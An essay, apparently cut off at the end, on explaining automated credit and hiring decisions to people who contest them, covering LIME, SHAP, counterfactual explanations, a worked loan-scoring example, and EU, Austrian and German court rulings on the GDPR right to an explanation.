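# Designing AI explanations for regulators, litigants and auditors who contest a decision

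## What changes when the reader of an explanation is an opponent

Banks, employers, universities and public authorities use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a university place or a benefit. Many of these systems are machine-learning models, which are formulas whose weights a computer has fitted to records of past cases. They turn dozens or hundreds of facts about a person into a score. When the score goes against someone, that person may ask why, and researchers in explainable AI have developed many methods for answering. The question also matters legally in the European Union, where the main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions.

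Much of the work on AI explanations began with a friendly reader in mind. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates its method with a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The method marks sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor then uses medical knowledge to decide whether to rely on the prediction. Nobody here gains from a misleading explanation. A borrower who is refused a loan is in a different position, because the bank writes the explanation and the borrower may use it against the bank.

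Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, everyone involved wants the system to work as well as possible, as when developers look for bugs, scientists explore data or, to a degree, doctors make a diagnosis. In an adversarial context, the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, as when a customer wants to contest a loan refusal as discriminatory. Because the bank can foresee that use, it has no incentive to give real insight into its system and some incentive to choose an explanation that gives the customer no grounds for a challenge. In a version for general readers, Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, contrast the loan with the early detection of cancer, where programmer, doctor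 and patient all want a correct diagnosis with plausible reasons.

The distinction concerns relationships, so the same software can fall on either side of it. A bank's own analyst may run an explanation method on the loan model to find a fault, and the bank may send the method's output to a customer the next day. The bank and the customer also share some interests. A lender that turns away someone who would have repaid loses money, and would like to know. But it may not want to tell the customer, because an institution whose error comes to light may lose trust or face liability, as Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

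Bordt and colleagues also examined the common hope that explanations create trust. Explanations between people often do. An expert who expects further questions has a reason to be truthful, since a bad explanation will damage their credibility later. But a refused applicant may get one letter and never deal with the lender again, in which case the lender lacks that reason.

### The parties and what each has to prove

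The explanation provider is the organisation that runs the system and accounts for its results. The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about. A challenger is anyone who uses the explanation to dispute the decision, and different challengers must show different things.

A litigant disputes a particular decision, usually one about themselves, and needs evidence that bears on that case, such as a wrong entry in the file, the use of a forbidden consideration, or a departure from the provider's own rule. A regulator asks whether the system complies with the law for everyone it affects, and can often compel the provider to cooperate. An auditor evaluates a system against criteria fixed in advance, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the provider's own advertising. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors,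 external auditors hired by the organisation, and third-party auditors it does not hire, such as journalists and non-profit groups. Regulators can also act as third-party auditors. A hired auditor usually works under a contract that defines the scope of the audit, which matters when the client would prefer a clean result.

Cen and Alur write the task of an auditor or regulator as a statistical test. Let f be the system and g(f) a measure of how far it exceeds what a rule allows, so that the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For a rule that two groups' approval rates may differ by at most η, the measure is

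g(f) = |approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 2| − η

If the rates are 62% and 54% and the rule allows a gap of 5 points, the gap exceeds the limit by 3 points, so g(f) is 3 points and the system fails. In practice the auditor has only a sample, so the result can depend on what the auditor presumes at the start. An auditor who presumes compliance must find enough evidence to reject it, and a provider can make that harder by disclosing little. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the provider has a reason to disclose more, because it then needs the evidence. Cen and Alur apply this to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but does not specify which presumption auditors should use. If auditors presume compliance, employers do best by releasing as little historical data as they can.

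How much an auditor must see depends partly on how far the auditor can trust the provider. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of small models they had trained. When the auditor was estimating the gap in average predictions between two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. That access was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to catch a developer who falsely presented the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's query. Companies resist giving such access, citing trade secrets and privacy.

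A successful audit does not settle a litigant's claim. Cen and Alur concede that their kind of test would not necessarily reveal whether the model made a mistake in a specific case. A lender can also wrong one applicant and still pass a test of group averages.

### Justification, recourse and contestation

Explanations also serve different purposes, of which Huang and Grote distinguish three. Justification concerns whether an organisation should use the system at all, which depends on whether it is reliable, fair and lawful for the whole population it affects. Recourse helps a person obtain a better decision next time. Contestation seeks to have a past decision reversed because it was wrong or unlawful. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse takes the decision as valid, while contestation presumes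 that it may be incorrect.

Who bears the burden of proof depends on what the explanation is for. Developers and the organisations that use a model have to show that it is reliable, and ordinary people can reasonably leave the checking to experts, but a person who contests a decision has to find the error. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that suffices to start a review from evidence that suffices to overturn the result. On their account, a contestable decision must offer enough evidence to meet the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. Meeting that standard entitles the challenger to a review but does not by itself overturn the result.

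In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) hoped their method would help people understand a decision, contest it and alter the next one. Huang and Grote doubt that one explanation can serve both recourse and contestation, because the two tend to need different facts. Recourse needs facts that a person can change, such as income or work experience. Contestation often depends on facts that the person cannot easily change and that the provider should have ignored, such as race, age or disability. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejection after personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. Suppose that either more work experience or a higher score on the personality test would have got him hired. An employer who mentions only the experience gives him useful career advice but leaves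 out the fact his case depends on.

### How the usual explanations work

Most of the methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a decision after the model has made it and do not make the model any simpler. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the result.

LIME is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with the flu example. It generates many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives the copies closest to the original the most weight. Then it fits a simple formula g to the results, usually a weighted sum with few terms, by making this quantity small:

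Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original case, z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for that copy, and D is the distance between x and z. The weights in g are the explanation. They describe the model only in a neighbourhood of x, whose width is set by σ. Wachter and colleagues showed with a curve of a single variable that the fitted line can slope up or down depending on this width, so the same input may appear to raise the score or to lower it.

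SHAP starts from a comparison. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint gain among the players of a game. The calculation begins with the average prediction for a reference population. It then brings in the facts about this person one at a time and records how much each moves the expected prediction. Because the order can matter, it averages over all orders. The shares φ add up exactly to the person's score:

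f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … , where φ₀ is the average prediction

If the model is a weighted sum and we assume its inputs are independent, each input's share is φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ). This is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between this person's value and the average value.

A counterfactual explanation names changed inputs that would have changed the decision. The example of Wachter and colleagues is an applicant whom a lender refuses at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered case x′ that reaches the desired output y′ and stays close to the real case x. It minimises

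λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

and raises λ until the output is near enough to y′. The second term adds up the changes, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation, MAD). This way of measuring distance favours answers that alter only a few features, which makes them easy to put in a letter.

An interpretable model needs none of these methods because it is simple enough for a reader to recalculate the result from the rule itself, such as a points table. Lundberg and Lee themselves wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting.

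### One refused loan

Take a lender whose rule is simple enough to check by hand:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands + 2 × years of credit history − 0.4 × debt in thousands

The lender approves applicants who score at least 25. One applicant has an income of 40,000, two years of credit history and a debt of 10,000. The applicant's score is 20 + 4 − 4 = 20, so the lender refuses. The average applicant has an income of 44,000, six years of credit history and a debt of 8,000, and scores 30.8. The SHAP formula for weighted sums divides the 10.8-point gap between the two scores as follows.

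| Input | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | Share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.5 | 40 | 44 | −2 |
| Credit history (years) | 2 | 2 | 6 | −8 |
| Debt (thousands) | −0.4 | 10 | 8 | −0.8 |

On this basis the lender can write that a short credit history was the main reason for refusing the loan, or that the applicant would have got it with 10,000 more income, which would have added exactly the missing five points. Both letters would be true, but the first suggests waiting a few years and the second finding a better-paid job. Another two and a half years of history would also have been enough. Paying off the whole debt would not, because it would have raised the score only to 24.

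The lender can shift the emphasis further without writing anything false. If it compares the applicant with a group that averages 50,000, two years and 10,000, income now accounts for the whole shortfall of five points and credit history for none of it. The choice of distance measure has a similar effect on the counterfactual. If the typical deviation is 10,000 for income and two years for history, the income change has a distance of 10/10 = 1 and the history change 2.5/2 = 1.25, so income is the "closest" route to approval. If the typical deviation for history is five years, the history change has a distance of 0.5 and becomes the closest. Huang and Grote use the term "explanation hacking", taken from the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, for providers who pick among true counterfactuals to suit themselves.

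### What a challenger still cannot know

Neither letter shows whether the data were right. Suppose the lender overlooked an old account and the applicant really has five years of credit history. The correct score is 20 + 10 − 4 = 26, an approval. The letter about credit history might prompt the applicant to check that entry, but the letter about income would not. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant with a wrongly recorded debt-to-income ratio and likewise conclude that, because clerical errors are more or less random, nobody can guarantee that the chosen counterfactual will involve the faulty entry. They would have the bank show applicants their records. Wachter and colleagues were more hopeful that counterfactuals would help people find errors, because a file may hold tens of thousands of items and a counterfactual narrows the search. That is a fair point about large files, but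 it has little force for a lender that relied on three numbers and could print all of them.

A challenger also needs to know that the lender applied this rule. Given the rule and the three numbers, the applicant can recompute the 20. With a complicated model, the applicant has to trust the lender. Bordt and colleagues observe that even checking whether an explanation relates to the system at all requires query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the results. They argue that an examiner with query access should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly. This is persuasive for a regulator studying a system in use. It helps a litigant less, because queries test only the current model, and the lender may have replaced the one that produced the refusal. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues wanted providers either to compute counterfactuals at the time of the decision or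 to keep a record of the model as it was then.

A challenger can also dispute whether the rule predicts repayment. The −8 in the table means that this formula gives the applicant eight points less than the average for credit history, but it isn't evidence that people with short histories default. To test that, the challenger needs the model's track record, which is incomplete because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even a model with a good record can be wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a health model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan man because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5%, and the explanation doesn't include the medical knowledge he needs to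 show it.

It is just as hard to tell from a single letter how similar people were treated. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on data about American law students, with race among the inputs, to predict first-year grades. They then asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average score. The counterfactuals included a change of race for the black students in their examples but not for the white students. A counterfactual that changes race proves that the prediction for that person depended on race, but one that leaves race alone doesn't prove the prediction was independent of it, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends. Wachter and colleagues conceded that their method does not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias. The loan rule above doesn't use race, but its two points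 for every year of credit history could greatly disadvantage recent immigrants. The lender may also have waived the threshold for other people who scored 20. To find out, a challenger needs the lender's records of other applicants.

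## The Dun & Bradstreet case: a credit refusal before the EU's highest court

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as unable to pay. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that sold the assessment, had arrived at it. Other people's records became an issue in the dispute, which reached the Court of Justice of the European Union after several years. The court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (2025) was the first to explain in detail what a company must tell someone about an automated decision.

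The case depends on two provisions of the GDPR. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Article 22(3) lets them contest the decision, give their point of view and demand that a human intervene. Article 22(1) in principle forbids fully automated decisions that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court had already held that a credit agency's score can be such a decision when the agency's client relies heavily on it.

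### A very good score and a refusal

The customer, called CK in the court papers, first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to say no more than it already had. It had sent CK little more than a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not enable her to understand how the company had reached the score, but it did not specify what the company had to hand over. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

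When CK took the city's refusal to the Administrative Court in Vienna, the court noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had shown her indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the credit refusal had found that she could not afford €10 a month. The court took this discrepancy as a clear sign that the company's information was contrary to the facts.

CK could spot the contradiction only because she knew the operator had refused her. If the company had shown her a poor score with an equally inaccurate account of its causes, she would have had nothing to compare that account with.

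### What the expert wanted her to see

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had given CK for each factor in the formula
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

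Without the intervals, a person could find the wrong age in her file but would not know whether it was worth disputing. Suppose a scoring company gives everyone aged 25 to 34 a value of 3 for age and everyone aged 35 to 44 a value of 5. A woman of 36 loses two points before weighting if the company has recorded her as 33, but none if it has recorded her as 39.

With all four items CK could recompute her score. But that would not settle her case, because a company could send her a formula that reproduces the very good score and that it never used for the operator. The expert therefore wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after hers. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, described this as full information on at least 25 comparable cases, with the names left in.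 (An advocate general is a member of the Court who proposes an answer before the judges decide, and they need not follow it.)

If one formula reproduces CK's score and 25 others, the company is much less likely to have made it up for CK. The test works only if the list of scores is genuine, and including names would make a false list riskier to produce. But the names would also reveal 25 people's finances to a stranger, so the Vienna court asked whether only a court or authority should see them.

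### What the Court of Justice decided

Legal scholars had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a "right to explanation". Article 22(3) doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the preamble, which helps judges interpret the law and is not binding by itself. In 2017, Luciano Floridi and two of the three researchers who proposed counterfactual explanations, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argued that the right does not exist in the GDPR. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that year that "meaningful" information should be understood by what it allows people to do. Scholars also disagreed about whether people could learn only how a system works in general or also why it had reached a particular result, according to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc (2024).

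The Court of Justice settled both points in paragraph 57. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and the result in their case. The judges based this on the link between that provision and Article 22(3). They held in paragraph 55 that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), including the right to contest a decision. They added in paragraph 56 that people cannot fully use those rights if they do not understand the reasons for the decision. The law thus ties the content of an explanation to the right to contest.

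Under paragraph 58, the provider must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A general description of credit scoring would therefore not meet this requirement, and neither would a plausible account of some other calculation. The Court did not consider whether an approximation, such as the simple formula that LIME fits around a single case, would.

Paragraph 59 conflicts with much of the expert's list. The judges held that a provider cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But under paragraph 61, even the operator of a very complicated system must enable people to understand which of their data it used.

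The judges wrote only that "mere communication" of the formula is not enough, which does not bar CK from receiving it. Richard de la Tour had expressly left companies free to disclose their algorithms together with an intelligible explanation. But a company that does not want to disclose its formula can now point out that the Court did not require it to. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, criticise the judges for thinking only of the consumer, who would struggle with the mathematics, and overlooking the specialists who could simplify the formula for her, audit it or support her in court. They are right, because CK's difficulty in reading a formula is a good reason to give her an explanation as well, but not a reason to withhold the formula from her expert.

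In paragraph 62 the judges suggested that the Vienna court could instead find it transparent enough for the company to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation but could be much more informative. In the example of the refused loan, the lender might say only that 10,000 more income would have secured approval. Or it might say how every extra thousand of income, every year of credit history and every thousand of debt changes the score. For a rule as simple as the one in the example, that amounts to disclosing the formula in plain words. In a complicated model, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the lender has to choose which variations to report. That choice makes explanation hacking possible, which Langenbucher and Bauer warn is hard to detect without access to the model.

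The Court dealt separately with the contradiction between the two scores. If Dun & Bradstreet had never given CK the profile it prepared for the operator, she could demand that profile under her general right to see her data (paragraph 64). The company must also explain why the actual result differed from the one it had attributed to "equal weighting" (paragraph 65). This requirement helps only people who have already found a discrepancy, but it may be the most useful part of the judgment for CK, because a general account of the scoring method would not explain hers.

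### Who may see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet could rely on an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would endanger a trade secret. In paragraph 75 the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because a member state may not fix the outcome in advance when EU law requires the interests to be weighed case by case. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but under recital 63 this protection should not lead to a refusal of all information.

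The judges set out a procedure in its place. A provider that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person contesting the decision may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but only as far as that person needs for effective legal protection. The list of other people's scores would go through the same procedure.

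This improves a challenger's position, since the provider can no longer settle the matter by claiming a trade secret. But the procedure may still prevent her from seeing the evidence. The Vienna court had warned that if only a judge saw the material, CK might be unable to check the explanation or contest the decision. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, EU law allows a less drastic restriction, under which judges can limit access to confidential documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each party and the parties' lawyers. The Vienna court referred to those rules, but the Court of Justice did not require such a group. A group like this would have helped CK, because someone on her side could have put her data into the formula.

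### Whether she can check the explanation herself

The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can determine that the decision was actually based on it. Richard de la Tour said yes, and wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy and check for an objectively verifiable link between the method and the result. The judges did not adopt this condition. In paragraph 38 they merged the question with two others and asked instead whether a person may demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure actually applied. In their answer, they repeated that the explanation must concern the real procedure and be easy to understand, but they did not mention verification.

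The judgment can still be read as including verification. The words "actually applied" would achieve little if nobody could test them. The Court held that access must enable people to ensure that their data are correct and lawfully processed (paragraph 53), and CK would have a weak basis for contesting the decision if the explanation had to be taken on trust. On this reading, the Vienna court could still order disclosure of most of the items on the expert's list, because paragraph 62 describes only what that court "could" accept. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) lends this reading some support, since its subtitle states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, but the release does not bind the Court.

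On the narrower reading, CK may demand a true explanation but not the means to test it. The judges cited the point of the opinion that affirms the right to an explanation, but not the next point, which deals with verification. In paragraph 63 they placed the checking of personal data under the general right of access, which would let CK find a wrong birth date but not a wrong formula. Only the company can compute the kind of explanation that paragraph 62 would allow.

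The narrower reading fits the text better. The Vienna court had asked about verification and the advocate general had recommended it, so the judges can hardly have left it out by accident. A false explanation is still unlawful on this reading, but the person who receives it can discover the falsehood only with the help of an authority or a court, or from a contradiction as plain as CK's.

Richard de la Tour demanded verification but ruled out any duty to disclose the algorithm. AlgoSoc pointed to this tension before the judgment and doubted that his suggestion of anonymised comparison cases would resolve it. Such cases might help CK understand her score, but they would not show how the company had calculated it. AlgoSoc thought a strict test might lead companies to use simpler or interpretable models for serious decisions. Richard de la Tour conceded that an intelligible explanation may contain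 too little to verify, and that the missing material may be a trade secret. He, too, would then send that material to an authority or court.

The Vienna court had asked whether a judge who receives the secret material should independently verify the company's account. The Court of Justice answered only that the judge must balance the interests and decide how much to disclose, so its ruling does not guarantee that anyone will check the explanation. Langenbucher and Bauer propose to fill this gap with a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, which would inspect the model and produce standardised explanations. This is more ambitious than the Court's procedure, which begins only when a provider claims that something needs protection. The provider would also no longer choose the counterfactuals, as long as the intermediary inspected the model that had made the decision.

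### Austrian decisions since the judgment

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so the Vienna court had to determine what CK would receive. Other Austrian bodies soon applied the ruling. In a letter of 11 March 2025, the data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), advised the trade association of the country's credit agencies that a general description of the agencies' methods would probably not be enough and that explanations had to concern the individual case. Agencies that claimed a trade secret would have to submit the material to the authority, which reminded them that it could impose fines.

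One agency had already failed to cooperate in this way. On 28 May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled on a complaint from 2018 (*Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, from the trade site PPC Land, 2025). The agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed that its scoring method was secret, but it never submitted the supposedly secret material, though the court repeatedly asked for it. It had also claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. During the proceedings, it emerged that the agency had sent clients two scores for him in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good credit. The court gave the agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

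The most detailed application of the judgment came on 25 September 2025, when the Datenschutzbehörde decided a complaint against KSV1870, a credit agency, and an energy supplier. The complainant had hired a service to arrange his electricity and gas contracts. In October 2023 the service applied to the supplier on his behalf, and within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of poor credit. By his account, KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403, on a scale where lower is better. A later letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone with 400 or more.

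If those numbers are right, he missed the threshold by only a few points, and a useful explanation would have told him which entries in his file could explain the gap. KSV1870 instead listed the variables that might enter the score and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority dismissed this as trivial because no other kind of effect is possible. It concluded that he could not judge whether his data were correct or make effective counterarguments.

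The authority ordered both companies to disclose the specific data behind the score and the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation. They also had to explain how much each input mattered, how it influenced the result, and what the score could mean for a contract, all in terms an average person would understand. The order requires more than a few counterfactuals but less than the expert had wanted for CK, and it mentions neither the complete formula nor other people's scores. The complainant could argue with such an explanation, but he would still have to trust that it described the real calculation.

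The authority banned KSV1870 from calculating such scores about him for automated decisions without his consent. This was his greatest success, and it did not depend on an explanation. The authority held that the agency had no right to make the automated decision because it had no contract with him and he had not consented. The supplier had acted lawfully in automating the refusal, but it still owed him an explanation. It received at least 6,000 applications a month, and checking each by hand for half an hour would have taken 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees. Speed also mattered to him, because by the time the supplier offered him another tariff in January 2024, he had signed a less favourable contract elsewhere. KSV1870 later rechecked his score by hand and improved it, after he had threatened to sue over incorrect data.

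A provider can avoid these duties if a human actually makes the decision. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned software that the public employment service uses to estimate job seekers' prospects. The Federal Administrative Court found the system lawful because advisers kept full authority and could override its recommendations, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR*. The judgment appears to date from 1 September 2025.

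In June 2026 the country's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), limited the right to an explanation in another way. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain its logic because such scores can influence whether a shop lets someone pay later. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. It held that the right exists only if a concrete automated decision significantly affected the man, and the lower court had not established that one did. CK would easily have met this condition because she had been refused credit. Someone who was only offered fewer ways to pay would find it harder, because the shop knows what role the score played and the customer may not. CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU’s top court to clarify rules* reports that the Austrian Supreme Court has asked the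 Court of Justice whether an automated refusal of payment by instalments is serious enough to count under Article 22.

On the same day in June, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof decided a case that bears on the expert's list. A man wanted the statistical values that a credit agency had used in his score. He argued that they were his personal data because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. The court disagreed, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026). It held that a score is personal data but the general statistics used to calculate it are not. People therefore cannot obtain those statistics through the general right of access, which the Court of Justice had told people to use if they want to check their data. The Austrian judges left open whether an agency must disclose such values as part of the logic under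 Article 15(1)(h). If it doesn't have to, a person might see her address and final score but not the value the agency assigned to her neighbourhood.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would reword Article 22 so that a fully automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. A company like the energy supplier would then no longer need to show that manual checks were unaffordable. The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. PPC Land reports that the EU's data protection bodies warned in a joint opinion that this would significantly narrow the concept of personal data, and that the Dutch government raised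 serious concerns. The changes were still a proposal in mid-2026. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, said in its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (December 2025) that it expected the Council and the European Parliament to negotiate for at least two to three years.

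## SCHUFA: from a secret credit score to a published points table

Germany's largest credit agency, SCHUFA, has gone further than the Court of Justice required. The private company holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Banks, phone companies and online shops ask it for a score before they sign a contract. For years SCHUFA treated the calculation as a trade secret, but in March 2026 it introduced a score that people can add up themselves from a table of points. The change gives some idea of how much an interpretable model helps people dispute a score.

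### How a score became a decision

By then SCHUFA had spent years in a legal dispute over a single loan refusal. In July 2018 a woman applied to the German lender TeamBank for €5,000. TeamBank asked SCHUFA for a score and turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it listed the types of data it generally uses but withheld the formula. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse found this sufficient in 2020, so she went to court. In 2021 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether a credit score falls under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

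SCHUFA argues in such cases that it only supplies a number and the lender decides. If that were right, nobody would owe the applicant a useful explanation, because the lender does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA did not make the decision.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score automatically and a third party relies heavily on that score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The GDPR forbids such decisions in principle, as the think tank cep points out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*.

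The company that knows the calculation therefore has to explain it. But this duty also depends on how heavily the lender relied on the score, which an applicant usually cannot see. German courts later disagreed about who has to prove that reliance.

### The Wiesbaden ruling

The Wiesbaden court decided the woman's case on 19 November 2025. Her score was 85.96%, labelled "significantly increased to high risk". SCHUFA's scores estimate the percentage of people with similar data who will meet their payments, so SCHUFA expected about 14 in 100 such people to default.

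The applicant had a sound payment history, including a mortgage. But her score came from a scorecard that SCHUFA used only for TeamBank's EasyCredit loans, according to PPC Land. These loans attract riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans, and the scorecard took their past defaults into account. SCHUFA offered this as an explanation, but the court found that it did not show why she in particular had scored badly.

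TeamBank said that it also considered income and existing debts. The court nevertheless found that it relied heavily enough on the score, because a lender that uses a special scorecard for one product must give the result substantial weight. SCHUFA therefore had to tell her:

- which of her data it had used, and whether her neighbourhood had played a part
- which factors had influenced the score most, in order
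- how changes to individual entries would have altered the score
- why these kinds of data help to predict repayment
- why 85.96% counted as a high risk

SCHUFA could still withhold the formula, the exact weights, the make-up of its comparison groups and those groups' payment records. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), summarizing the court's press release, also says that SCHUFA need not disclose its algorithm but must provide more than abstract or general information.

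This is much more useful than a list of data types. If the top-ranked factor rested on a wrong entry, the woman would know which entry to dispute first. But she could not recalculate the 85.96%, because a ranking has no numbers to add up. She would also have to take the fourth item on trust, because SCHUFA must tell her why a factor predicts repayment but may withhold the records that would show whether it does.

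SCHUFA's plans weakened its claim to secrecy. In April 2025 it had announced that the new score would replace more than 250 possible factors with twelve criteria, and that it would publish the points for each. Given these plans, the judges saw no plausible reason for the company to keep refusing to explain the old score in detail. That argument works well against SCHUFA, but it would not help someone facing a company with no plans to publish how its scores work.

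More than seven years after TeamBank refused the loan, the court ordered the data protection commissioner to take action against SCHUFA and left him to decide how. It also allowed an appeal, including a direct one to the Federal Administrative Court.

### Where the German courts disagreed

A civil court in Bavaria, the regional court (Landgericht, or LG) in Bayreuth, had already ordered SCHUFA in April 2025 to explain the scores it had sent out in response to 19 enquiries about one woman. She had applied to several banks for small loans, mostly of €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused her. Under the judgment, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), SCHUFA must state what each score would have been without each item of data.

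The judges anticipated one weakness of this method. Suppose a model deducts 50 points for unpaid bills, however many there are, and a person's file contains two. Removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears to have lowered it. The court therefore told SCHUFA to group similar entries and state the effect of removing them all together. The order does not mention entries of different kinds that hide each other's effect in the same way, such as an unpaid bill and an insolvency.

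LG Bayreuth defended this form of explanation mainly as recourse, because it would help the woman avoid behaviour that lowers her score. It also helps people contest a score, since it shows how much each entry counted, including false ones. The judges thought competitors could use the mathematical formula but she could not. They also awarded her €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness she had described, although they thought the banks might well have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the law.

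In the same month, the Munich II regional court dismissed a similar claim. It held that the company had no duty to explain the logic of a score unless an automated decision had taken place, and that it could in any case invoke trade secrecy for its algorithm. The claimant's suspicion that the company had left something out did not entitle them to more information.

The courts' most important disagreement was over how to prove that a lender had relied on the score. SCHUFA argued in Bayreuth that its contracts forbid clients to process the score automatically. The judges were not persuaded, because SCHUFA offered no evidence of how its clients actually decided. They presumed that lenders who pay for a score rely on it, and thought it highly unusual for a lender to recheck a refusal individually in mass business. The woman still had to go through the list of enquiries and say which had ended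 in a refusal. Other courts, including Munich's higher regional court, demanded stricter proof.

The courts also disagreed about what a score is. LG Landshut (2025) called it a value judgment, which cannot be "incorrect". On that view, a person can have a wrong entry corrected but cannot claim that the score itself is wrong. LG Bayreuth treated the score as a statement of fact because SCHUFA had described it as the result of a scientifically sound procedure.

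The courts disagreed less about scoring in general. In July 2025 the higher regional court in Munich (OLG München, 2025) found no basis for banning every form of automated scoring and called for a balancing of interests in each case. LG Bayreuth had likewise refused to declare SCHUFA's scoring unlawful without reference to a particular score and client.

### What the Federal Court of Justice settled

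Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on the matter on 21 October 2026. One claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA with a table of scores that he could not understand. His estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank, and the letter gave no reason for the difference (Pfitzer, 2026, *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*).

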